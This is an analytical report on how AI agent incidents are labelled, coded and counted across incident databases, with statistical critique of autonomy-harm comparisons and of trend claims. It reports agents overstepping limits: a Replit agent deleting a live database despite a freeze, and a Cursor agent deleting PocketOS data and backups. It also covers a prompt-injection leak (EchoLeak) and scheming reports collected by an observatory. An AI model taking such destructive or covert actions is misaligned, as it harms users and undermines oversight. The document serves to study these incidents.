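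The Index also contains evidence that some agents with real autonomy operate without being labelled as AI. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling other people that they are dealing with an AI. Six identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does, and only seven have stable public identifiers that a website can check. The owner of an online shop could easily mistake one of the most autonomous products on the market for a human customer and record its visit that way.

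### Nate and the hidden workers

Outside reviewers see manuals and finished results, but the evidence that would settle a dispute about automation is often in a company's internal records, as in the criminal case over the shopping app Nate. Nate promised that a customer who saw a pair of sneakers on any shopping site could "skip the checkout" by tapping once, and AI would choose the size, enter the address and pay.

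In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Saniger told investors that Nate could make purchases "without human intervention", except in certain "edge cases" where the AI failed. According to the indictment, the actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly because of his claims about automation.

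These are allegations, and the law presumes Saniger innocent unless prosecutors prove them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, filed a parallel civil action, but a second case about the same company does not independently confirm the allegations. Fortune (2025) offers a little more support, noting that The Information had reported on Nate's use of human labor in 2022. Prosecutors do not claim that the technology was entirely made up. Nate had bought AI software and hired data scientists to develop it, and *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (The National, 2025) quotes the indictment as saying automation was "always the goal".

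Elsayed distinguishes several kinds of false claim about AI in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026). One is "overstated autonomy", as when a company advertises a service as fully autonomous although people do part of the work. Another is selling a rules-based workflow as AI. The allegations against Nate fit both kinds in part. In late 2021, before the holiday season, Saniger allegedly had engineers build simple bots to handle some purchases, after repeatedly telling people that Nate didn't use bots.

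The customer couldn't have told whether a contractor, a bot or an AI agent had placed the order, because the sneakers arrived in each case. A trial run can expose a chatbot that vendors sell as an agent, since the chatbot never makes the purchase, but it can't expose hidden workers. The evidence in this case was on an internal "automation rate dashboard", and prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees to keep the figures secret. If a contractor had ordered the wrong size, the customer would have blamed the AI.

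Cases like this show that extreme mislabeling can happen, but not how often. Prosecutors look for deception they can prove, so they would not pursue honest misuses of "agent."

### An AI label on an ordinary mouse

A wrong label can distort data a second time if it changes what people report about a product. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested this with a computer mouse. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets of various sizes and distances under three conditions. The researchers presented the mouse as an ordinary one in the first, claimed that "predictive AI" was correcting its movements in the second, and claimed that AI was adjusting it to the participant's heart rate and sweat in the third. The mouse and its settings were identical throughout.

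The task is based on Fitts' law, a 1954 formula that relates the time needed to hit a target to the target's distance and width. The task gives a score called throughput, in bits per second, that combines speed and accuracy. Every participant completed all three conditions, in varying order, and made 675 clicks in total.

| Average result | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
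| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Perceived usability (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

The false claims raised expectations by about two points on a seven-point scale, which is a large effect. The condition accounted for 46% of the variation in expectations, after allowing for stable differences between participants. Throughput, errors and workload did not differ significantly between conditions. Usability seemed to fall in the biosensor condition, but the difference was not significant in the test best suited to the data. With 28 participants, the study could have missed small effects on any of these measures.

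In interviews afterwards, most participants reported noticing some kind of AI support. They described the "predictive" mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and nobody suspected a trick, even when the interviewer asked directly about deception. This is worrying for anyone who runs surveys, because the question "Does the AI in your mouse help you?" would have drawn many positive answers about a feature that didn't exist.

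The result may not transfer fully to the word "agent". Besides the label, the researchers used technical pop-up messages, staged a connection error and had participants rest a hand on a fake sensor, so it was reasonable for participants to expect better performance. Von Felten and colleagues do cite earlier work in which people judged the same system to be more complex and more competent when it was labelled "AI" rather than "computer". But a firm whose vendor renames an assistant as an agent already knows that the product has AI, so its expectations could change less.

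Labels probably affect some survey questions more than others. A manager predicting how much time "agents" will save next year has little to rely on except the label and the sales pitch. The product's name should matter much less when the manager can check a record, such as how many refunds the software paid last month without approval.

### Who gets the blame

Incident coders face a different problem, because they usually know a product only through someone else's account of it. An experiment by Carro and Lagnado gives some idea of how much that account matters. Just over 50 people read each version of a story about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the AI chose to hack the accounts, rather than being ordered to by the user, its causal rating rose by about 0.7 standard deviations and the user's fell by about 1.2. Blame ratings rose from 47 to 74 out of 100 for the AI and fell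 from 87 to 50 for the user.

In a third version, the AI chose the goal as well as the method. That is a big step up in autonomy, but the ratings hardly changed. Readers rated the AI's causal role at 78, compared with 80 when it chose only the method. They apparently noticed whether the AI had followed orders or made its own choice, but paid little attention to how much it had chosen. Coders who rely on intuition may therefore struggle to separate the upper levels of an autonomy scale.

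These versions changed the facts of the story rather than the name of the product, so they don't directly measure the effect of a label. They also call the user who orders the hacking "a malicious user", but the one who only asks for money "a user". The second version repeatedly stresses that the AI acted on its own initiative. Some of the shift in blame could come from these differences in wording.

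Another experiment by Carro and Lagnado comes closer to testing labels. They kept the user's vague request for money and the resulting theft, but described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Participants gave the user a causal rating of 25, compared with 51 from earlier participants who had read about a single AI system. They rated the "agentic tool" 78 and the language model 69. The user did the same thing in both versions, but the user's rating was about half as high when the software was described in more detail. The two groups came from separate rounds of recruitment, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

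If coders react in the same way, a report that dwells on an "agent" and its components could lead them to overlook a person who approved a payment or gave the order. A coding form can guard against this with separate questions about who set the goal, who chose the method and who carried out the final action, each allowing "unknown" as an answer. It is uncertain how strongly coders would react, because the participants were members of the public who rated causes on a scale, while coders follow written instructions to sort events into categories. A database's managers could measure the effect on their own coders by giving two groups the same incident reports, with "agent" replaced by "assistant" in one set, and comparing how many events each group files as autonomous.

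## Which events incident databases count as agent incidents

The number of agent incidents in a database depends on which events it includes and which of the systems involved it classifies as agents. People make both decisions at the AI Incident Database (AIID) and at AIAAIC, a repository whose initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Language models make them at the OECD's incident monitor. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to reclassify events that AIID's editors have already included.

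### How an event gets in

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions that AIID's editors ask about each submission. They ask whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. An AI system counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. If a paper only shows how an attacker could trick an agent, editors file it as an "issue" and don't count it as an incident. They do accept allegations, because AIID doesn't rule on whether each claim is true.

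The October 2026 edition of the guide includes a rule against label inflation. Editors should use the tag "AI agent systems" only where the evidence shows "consequential, multi-step execution" through tools, permissions or delegated authority. Access to tools or the word "agent" in the marketing isn't enough. The rule is very useful for forecasting, but it is recent, and editors don't have to research older records again to apply it. So for some years, a chart of tagged incidents will partly show when editors started using the tag. Atherton and McGregor also warn that merging two tags can change totals without any new incident.

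*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) describes AIAAIC as the largest crowdsourced collection of AI incidents. AIAAIC covers controversies as well as harms, and some of its records are tagged "agentic". In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both. Each database therefore misses many of the agent incidents in the other.

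The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. Event Registry, a news monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards the groups that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other fields from three articles by different outlets.

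These models use only news text, so they are unlikely to catch the error when a reporter calls a chatbot an agent. The OECD says an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a much-discussed failure could be counted more than once. AIID's editors, by contrast, attach later articles and lawsuits to the original record. The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day and an average of 30, and doesn't explain the difference.

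The MIT tracker uses a language-model pipeline, built and run by the company Arcola AI, to sort AIID's reports by intent, timing, severity of harm, the system's main purpose and several other categories. MIT reports that the pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but advises readers to treat the resulting patterns as indicative. More accurate sorting would not add incidents that AIID's editors did not accept.

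| Database | Main source material | Who admits and classifies events | Autonomy field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | News, court filings, official reports | Editors | For some incidents only |
| AIAAIC | Media reports | Contributors and curators | None |
| OECD monitor | News | Language models | None listed |
| MIT tracker | AIID's reports | AIID's editors admit; a language model classifies | None listed |

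The amount of harm covered by one record also varies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could treat the scandal as one incident or treat the harm to each family as its own. Coding agents raise the same problem. Wang and colleagues describe an agent made by Lovable that wrote an access check backwards, so the check blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, which an analyst could count as a single incident or as one incident per application.

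### The CSET autonomy field

The exception in AIID comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET designed a set of extra fields for AIID incidents, and one of them asks how autonomously the system operated at the time. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* gives three levels:

- Level 1: the system acts with no simultaneous human oversight.
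- Level 2: the system acts while a person watches and can override it in real time.
- Level 3: the system makes suggestions, and a person chooses whether to follow them.

The field numbers its autonomy levels in the opposite direction from the scale by Feng and colleagues, where level 1 is the least autonomous. Merging the two without accounting for this would label the most autonomous incidents as the least autonomous. The field's strength is that it describes the event rather than the product. Two annotators also classify each incident independently before a review.

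However, most incidents had no CSET codes in September 2024, when Paeth and colleagues counted them on 214 of more than 750 incidents. They described the coded set as an illustration of what such coding can do. CSET's autonomy levels also measure only human oversight. A spam filter that deletes an important email while nobody is watching would be at level 1, even though it takes a single step, while a coding agent that works for an hour under its user's eye would be at level 2. An analyst therefore can't identify agents by selecting level 1 incidents, and would need another field for whether the system took several steps with tools. Under the AI Incident Database's instructions, CSET annotators answer "maybe" to whether an incident involved AI when they can't distinguish AI from ordinary automation or a system of expert rules.

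### Searching 3,754 records for agents

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find the agents in AIID and AIAAIC. On June 17, 2026, the two databases held 3,754 records between them, 2,249 in AIAAIC and 1,505 in AIID. The researchers searched in three ways:

- They checked more than 400 product names from AIAAIC against their definition of an agent, kept 98, and retrieved the incidents involving those products.
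- They took every incident with an "agentic" tag.
- They searched the titles for "agent" and "bot".

This produced 979 records, 29 of which were duplicates. The researchers read the source reports for the other 950 and rejected 255, leaving 695 incidents. Of the rejected records, 135 were not about an agent, 52 involved an agent that had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 concerned problems that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it, such as disputes over training data.

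Wang and colleagues define agents broadly, as systems that take in information, reason with some autonomy and act towards a user's goals. Under this definition, only 14% of apparent agent incidents (135 of 950) involve something else. Their corpus includes the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist and the ChatGPT answers that cited Guardian articles the newspaper had never published. They included such cases to compare how the same kind of failure looks at low and high autonomy. They coded 453 of the 695 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the system took the lead.

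242 is a much better starting point than 695 for counting agents that act through tools over several steps, but it isn't exact. The high-autonomy group includes a bot that posted comments on Reddit in 2020 and a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot. Some of the low-autonomy incidents may also involve true agents that users were closely supervising.

### Correcting the total

Wang and colleagues also checked what their search had missed. They took a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records that the search had not retrieved and applied the same criteria. Twenty-three of them, or 8.2%, belonged in the corpus. If the sample is representative, the search missed about

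2,775 × 23 ÷ 280 ≈ 228

incidents, and the two databases contain about 695 + 228 = 923 that meet the criteria.

| Estimated from the check | Retrieved | Not retrieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the criteria | 695 | 228 | 923 |
| Does not | 255 | 2,547 | 2,802 |
| Total | 950 | 2,775 | 3,725 |

With only 280 records checked, the 95% confidence interval for the missed share runs from 5.5% to 12.0%. That is 154 to 334 missed incidents, for a corrected total of 849 to 1,029. The estimate of 228 missed incidents may be slightly high, because the researchers removed duplicates from the retrieved records but not from the rest, so some of the 228 may duplicate incidents they already had.

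If an analyst had stopped after the search and published its 950 records, the total would have been within 3% of the corrected one, because the 255 wrongly included records and the 228 missing ones nearly cancel out. But 27% of the published records would not have met the criteria, and about a quarter of the incidents that met them would have been missing. Any breakdown of those 950 records by industry, year or type of harm would have included both errors.

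The near-match is also luck. If the databases' editors tagged agents more thoroughly, the same search might catch 90% of the 923 incidents instead of 75%, with the same number of false matches. The search total would then rise from 950 to about 1,086, and a chart would show 14% growth without any new incidents.

The errors don't cancel for high-autonomy incidents. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 23 missed incidents were high autonomy, so the corrected count could be anywhere from 242, if none of the missed incidents were high autonomy, to about 470, if all 228 were. Even at the top of that range, the search total of 950 would be about twice the number of high-autonomy incidents, so the broad definition distorts this count far more than the imperfect search does.

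### Do coders agree on what an agent is?

The two coders on Wang and colleagues' team mostly agreed. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.85 for whether to include each of 50 random candidates and 0.95 for the autonomy level of 139 incidents. But the same two people had developed the categories together and had only two levels of autonomy to choose from. Coders who hadn't helped develop the categories and had to choose among five levels would probably agree less.

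*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for how companies should govern agents, used language models to classify incidents. To test the proposal, the researchers collected reports of agent failures from AIID, the MIT AI Risk Repository, companies' own accounts and researchers' disclosures. They counted an incident only if the system had planned and used tools over several steps without close direction. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 363 candidates twice, using two differently worded versions of the instructions, and the kappa between its two sets of results was 0.83. When GPT-5.6-terra, a model from another company, was given the exact wording of one version, the kappa between the two models was 0.643.

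Disagreements doubled from 16 to 32, and they were mostly about whether a case was agentic rather than what had gone wrong. They affected only 9% of the candidates, but they changed the count substantially because few candidates qualified. Telukunta, who settled each disagreement, added 13 incidents that the first model had excluded and later removed one, raising the total from 50 to 62. A researcher using only the first model would have reported high consistency while missing almost a fifth of the final list. The OECD's monitor is exposed to the same problem because it uses models from a single company at every stage. Telukunta also helped design the framework, so the final list isn't a neutral standard.

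Counts from 2026 differ even more because of their definitions and sources. Telukunta and colleagues counted 62 agent incidents, Kumar and colleagues' registry lists 487, and Wang and colleagues counted 695. These totals measure different things. Telukunta and colleagues, for example, required a detailed account of how each failure happened and excluded driverless cars and other robots. A forecaster who treated the three totals as successive measurements of the same quantity could find almost any trend by choosing their order.

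### Two deleted databases

Incident records can omit important information even when they correctly call a system an "agent". In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes, then reported what it had done. Wang and colleagues classified the case as insufficient control because an instruction given in advance had not stopped the agent.

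AIAAIC's title for the same event is "AI coding assistant deletes company database". A search of titles for "agent" would miss it, so Wang and colleagues needed their other two routes. Among the news headlines they cite, Tom's Hardware described an "AI coding platform" that "goes rogue", and Business Insider described an "AI agent" that wiped a "code base" during a "test run". A test run can involve live data, but someone classifying the incident from these headlines could easily record it as a harmless trial, or as the loss of a program instead of customer records.

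In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, in about nine seconds. AIID's title attributes the deletion to a "Cursor AI Agent" and includes the word "reportedly". In the OECD monitor's record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the AI-written summary instead describes an "autonomous AI coding agent" that misinterpreted a routine task. The record gives the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete everything as the reason for including the event, and it also mentions a 30-hour outage.

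Wang and colleagues report that the agent had used an access token, a kind of password for software, that somebody had issued for managing web domains. The token also let the agent delete the company's live data, which was not apparent. On this account, the agent chose a destructive action and the permissions allowed it, so a safer token would have prevented the loss whatever the agent decided. The OECD's summary leaves out the token, so its readers would naturally blame the agent alone. Carro and Lagnado found a similar shift in blame in experiments when a description dwelt on an AI's own choices. Neither the OECD nor Wang and colleagues give the approval setting the agent was running under, which a coder would most need to rate its autonomy.

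The Guardian's headline, as Wang and colleagues cite it, leads with the agent's "confession" that it had violated every principle it was given. Such quotations are memorable but weak evidence. An apology written afterwards is less trustworthy than the reasoning a model writes while working, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that even this reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its output.

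### Relying on the press

AIID was inspired by aviation safety databases, but it relies mainly on news reports rather than specialist investigators. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied its 962 incidents and 4,743 reports as of March 2025. They agree with critics that news stories seldom contain enough detail for engineers to learn what failed. AIID has tried to fill the gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

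News coverage also affects which incidents enter the data. Atherton and McGregor expect AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Press attention also changes over time. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) found that coverage of robot accidents declined after 2018 and that reports about ChatGPT and similar systems surged in 2023. The number of reports entering AIID fell in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection, so measuring growth from that year would overstate it.

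The editors have reasonable answers to some of this. Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty about causes and harm is unavoidable in incident reporting, and that a database can manage it by marking which causes are known and which are only likely. Atherton and McGregor prefer court filings, regulators' notices and other primary documents when these establish what happened. But they note that an institution can be a good source on its own actions and still protect itself about who was responsible. Journalists are more independent but may have only partial access, so the strongest records often combine primary documents with news reports.

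According to the AI Incident Database, aviation has clear definitions and AI does not, so the database expands its admission rules as new cases appear. That is sensible for an archive, but it means that what counts as an incident changes over time. Richards and colleagues defend the news reports on different grounds, as good evidence of how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to a failure.

Limiting the database to incidents with full technical evidence would leave very few records, so the editors are probably right to use press reports. These reports can usually establish that a company lost its data, but they are much weaker evidence of how autonomously the software was acting, because permission settings and logs are rarely public.

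### What an agent incident report should contain

Wang and colleagues list five facts that neither AIID nor AIAAIC records for agent incidents: the autonomy level at which the agent ran, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. Their first point overlooks the CSET field, but that field covers too few incidents to make much difference. In the PocketOS case, a coder would learn far more from the number of actions since the last human input and whether there was a checkpoint than from the word "autonomous".

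Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include the information needed to find out why an agent failed: the exact version of the model and system, the tools the agent could use, what those tools allowed it to do, and the relevant parts of the activity log with private information removed. They also propose that companies keep the complete logs for investigators. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* already records what each agent could access and whether a safeguard worked, as far as public sources allow.

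Classifying an agent's autonomy in an incident takes less information than investigating the cause. The approval setting, the last human instruction and a list of the actions that followed would usually be enough, and a company could release these without publishing its customers' conversations or the details of its model. It would have to act quickly, because the only record of whether a person approved the harmful action may be deleted before an editor asks for it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for policy violations, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues also recommend longer storage where an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions.

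## Whether recorded harm rises with autonomy or over time

In the Agent Incident Registry, AI systems seem to do more harm when they act more independently. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects reports of misbehaving AI from social media, recorded almost five times as many incidents in early 2026 as in the previous autumn. Both projects look at what a system did, not how its vendor describes it, so they avoid the most obvious form of label inflation. But neither can show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident.

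### How the registry codes autonomy

Kumar and colleagues code each record by the highest level of independent action the system showed in the event. They class Microsoft 365 Copilot as an *assistant* in EchoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which a crafted email could make it leak data, because it read the email while responding to a user. An *approval-gated copilot* must ask for confirmation before taking a consequential action. The Replit agent that deleted a live database was *semi-autonomous* because it ran several consequential commands without approval, but within a task the user had given it. A bot called Remoteli was *fully autonomous* because it kept choosing and publishing posts without anyone checking them.

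Remoteli only published text, so a higher level on this scale means less supervision and not necessarily a more capable system.

The registry also separates realized harm from demonstrations. Enkrypt AI says on the registry's public page that harm is realized only when "a real party suffered real consequences". EchoLeak doesn't qualify because nobody documented harm to a customer, although the paper describing it calls it a "real-world" exploit.

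The rule keeps marketing out of the autonomy code, but the coder still knows how each event ended. When a database is deleted, it is obvious that nobody approved the deletion, whereas the approval settings may be unclear in a harmless demonstration. Coders could therefore give harmful events higher autonomy levels on average. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person could see them while reviewing, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement between independent coders.

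### Why the most autonomous systems look the most harmful

In 336 of the registry's 487 records, a generative AI system took the action itself. Among these, the share with realized harm was 8% at each of the two lowest autonomy levels (assistant and approval-gated), 24% at the semi-autonomous level and 54% at the fully autonomous level. The share at the highest level is more than six times the share at either of the lowest two, but this difference alone doesn't show that full autonomy makes harm more likely.

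The counts behind these percentages suggest a different explanation. The table splits the records by disclosure class, or how an event became public. Each cell gives the number of harmful records out of the total.

| Disclosure class | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
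| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Standardized to the same mix of classes | 23% | 28% | 22% | 32% |

At every level of autonomy, most attacks in the wild and most safety failures caused harm, while researchers' disclosures and demonstrations almost never did. The levels differ mainly in their mix of these records. Attacks and safety failures make up 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 31% for semi-autonomous systems and 56% for fully autonomous systems. These figures are close to the percentage of records at each level that involved harm. Assistants have a low share of harm largely because security researchers have reported so many flaws in them.

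Standardization removes this difference by recomputing each group's harm as if it had the same mix of disclosure classes. The 336 records contain 56 attacks or attempts in the wild, 38 safety failures, 164 responsible disclosures and 78 research demonstrations. Applying the assistants' own harm rate to each of these numbers gives

(56 × 2/3 + 38 × 4/4 + 164 × 1/57 + 78 × 0/19) ÷ 336 ≈ 23%

The same sum gives 28%, 22% and 32% for the other three groups. The figures no longer rise steeply from 8% to 54%, although fully autonomous systems still have the highest.

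These percentages are fragile because some depend on cells of one to four records. The 28% for approval-gated copilots comes entirely from two harmful events. If the one in the wild had been harmless, the figure would be 11%. If one of the assistants' three events in the wild had ended differently, their figure could be as low as 18% or as high as 29%. Even the fully autonomous group's lead depends partly on one research demonstration, in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. If that demonstration had caused no harm, the group's figure would fall from 32% to 28%.

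Kumar and colleagues separately standardized the full catalog, which also includes events in which the AI was the target, events in which a person acted on its output, and physical systems such as driverless cars. They got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These figures are higher because attacks and safety failures make up 41% of the full catalog but only 28% of the 336 records. The two sets should not be mixed, but both are much flatter than the raw figures. Kumar and colleagues, too, warn that the approval-gated cells are too small for a precise adjustment.

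None of this proves that autonomy is harmless. Disclosure class predicts whether a record involves harm in all but 28 of the 487 records, so adjusting for it is close to adjusting for harm itself. If removing human approval does cause more accidents, those accidents will enter the registry as safety failures, and standardization will remove part of the effect an analyst wants to measure. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues describe the comparison as a check on how events came to light, not as a causal adjustment.

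The raw percentages also depend on who publishes. The largest source, the security research site embracethered.com, accounts for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involve harm. Excluding it raises the overall harmful share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. A single researcher who reports many flaws that nobody has exploited can lower the harmful share and make agents in this catalog look safer.

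To measure the effect of autonomy, a company would need to run similar agents on similar tasks with different approval settings and count harmful events per thousand runs. The registry has no count of runs, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply its 54% by a projected number of autonomous agents.

### Disputed records and a commercial interest

It is sometimes unclear whether an AI system acted at all, or whether a person acted on its output. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 of the 487 records as debatable on this point. Of the 380 records they coded as an agent acting, including those about physical systems, 124 (33%) involved realized harm. The share is almost the same without the debatable records, at 100 of 315 (32%).

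They also calculated how low or high the group's harmful share could be if disputed labels were wrong. Moving the disputed records in or out of the group gives a range of 27% to 42%. Manski and Molinari recommend bounds of this kind, which don't require guessing how many labels are wrong. But these bounds cover only disputes over who acted. Nobody has calculated similar bounds for the autonomy levels, which matter more for the rise from 8% to 54%.

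Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collected and how they coded them. A corrections process independent of the employer was planned but not yet running when they froze the data. A security company benefits when people think autonomous agents are dangerous, so the researchers deserve credit for warning plainly against reading the autonomy figures that way. However, the registry's public page lets visitors filter records by autonomy, and someone who ignored disclosure class could reproduce the misleading pattern in a few minutes.

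Kumar and colleagues urge the same caution about trends over time. The yearly number of records and the harmful share both depend on the mix of attacks, accidents and researchers' reports, and the 2026 data stop on September 5. The most recent months in any incident chart are also likely to be incomplete, because some incidents come to light late. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

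### From 183,420 posts to 698 incidents

The strongest evidence of a rise over time comes from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory works and defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which are goals that differ from what the system's developer or user wants. The evidence consists of transcripts of conversations with AI systems, which people share on the social network X as screenshots or links.

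The pipeline reduces a very large number of posts to a few hundred incidents:

1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions told it to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
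3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Its instructions told it to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error over scheming. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 "scheming-related" incidents.

Fewer than one in 200 of the posts that reached Opus 4.6 scored 5 or more, so even a low false-positive rate could account for all of them. A rate of 0.5% among irrelevant posts would produce about 900 false positives.

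Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the model on 52 posts. Its scores agreed with the consensus of two experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.77 and 0.70). But the researchers chose some of those posts for containing the behaviors of interest, so the test is weak evidence of the model's precision among 183,420 mostly irrelevant posts. Their manual review concentrated on the highest-scoring incidents. Checking a random sample of the incidents that scored exactly 5 would have been more useful, since they made up 516 of the 698.

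The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. The statistical tests leave little doubt that the daily count increased, but they can't show why.

### What could make the count rise fivefold

An agent's misbehavior enters the count only after several things have happened:

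recorded incidents = uses of AI × share that go wrong × share that users post × share that the pipeline accepts

A 4.9-fold rise could come from any of these factors or a combination. For example, if use of agents doubled and users became 50% more likely to post what went wrong, misbehavior per use would need to rise by only about 60%. If use tripled and users became about 60% more likely to post, misbehavior per use would not need to rise at all.

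Wider use of agents probably explains a large part of the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several releases from the period, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. People who let an agent manage their files and email give it many more opportunities to disobey than people who ask a chatbot questions. The comparison with 1.7-fold growth in posts doesn't adjust for wider use, because it measures how much people talk about scheming, not how much they use agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use could explain the rise. To estimate a model's tendency to scheme, they would need to know how many times it could have schemed but didn't.

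The share of screened posts that counted as incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. If people had simply become keener to post complaints about AI, weak and strong reports should have risen at similar rates, and the share should have stayed about the same. However, people may also have become better at documenting misbehavior. Someone who sees a viral screenshot of an agent deleting files may take a screenshot when it happens to them, and a good screenshot raises the score. Merging duplicate posts can't remove this effect, since each user is reporting a different event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more attention to high-quality evidence could account for part of the rise.

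**Changed classification** is the weakest explanation for the period up to March, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues used one model and one scoring rubric for the reports. A constant false-positive rate would have made growth look smaller than it was. If 0.1% of screened posts were wrongly counted as incidents, there would have been 31 false incidents in the first period and 53 in the last, and true incidents would have risen from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold. The model's error rate could still have changed, because screenshots of agents running commands may be easier to mistake for deliberate disobedience than screenshots of chats, and they probably became more common.

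The data fit a rise in misbehavior per use, but they also fit a constant or even falling rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't reliably track changes in how inclined models are to scheme. Common Dreams nevertheless reported that AI systems were disobeying commands "nearly five times as often" as in October, although the observatory had measured only the number of reports, not the rate of misbehavior.

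The observatory misses many incidents. Many developers can't share transcripts from work, and less technical users may not notice anything unusual. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their cases. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by their models, according to a newsletter post that cites Axios (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Even an undercount of that size doesn't affect the growth figure if the share of incidents caught stays constant, but a rise in that share from 1% to 5% would by itself produce a fivefold increase in recorded incidents.

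### The July 2026 record

According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the observatory reported in August 2026 that it had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year.

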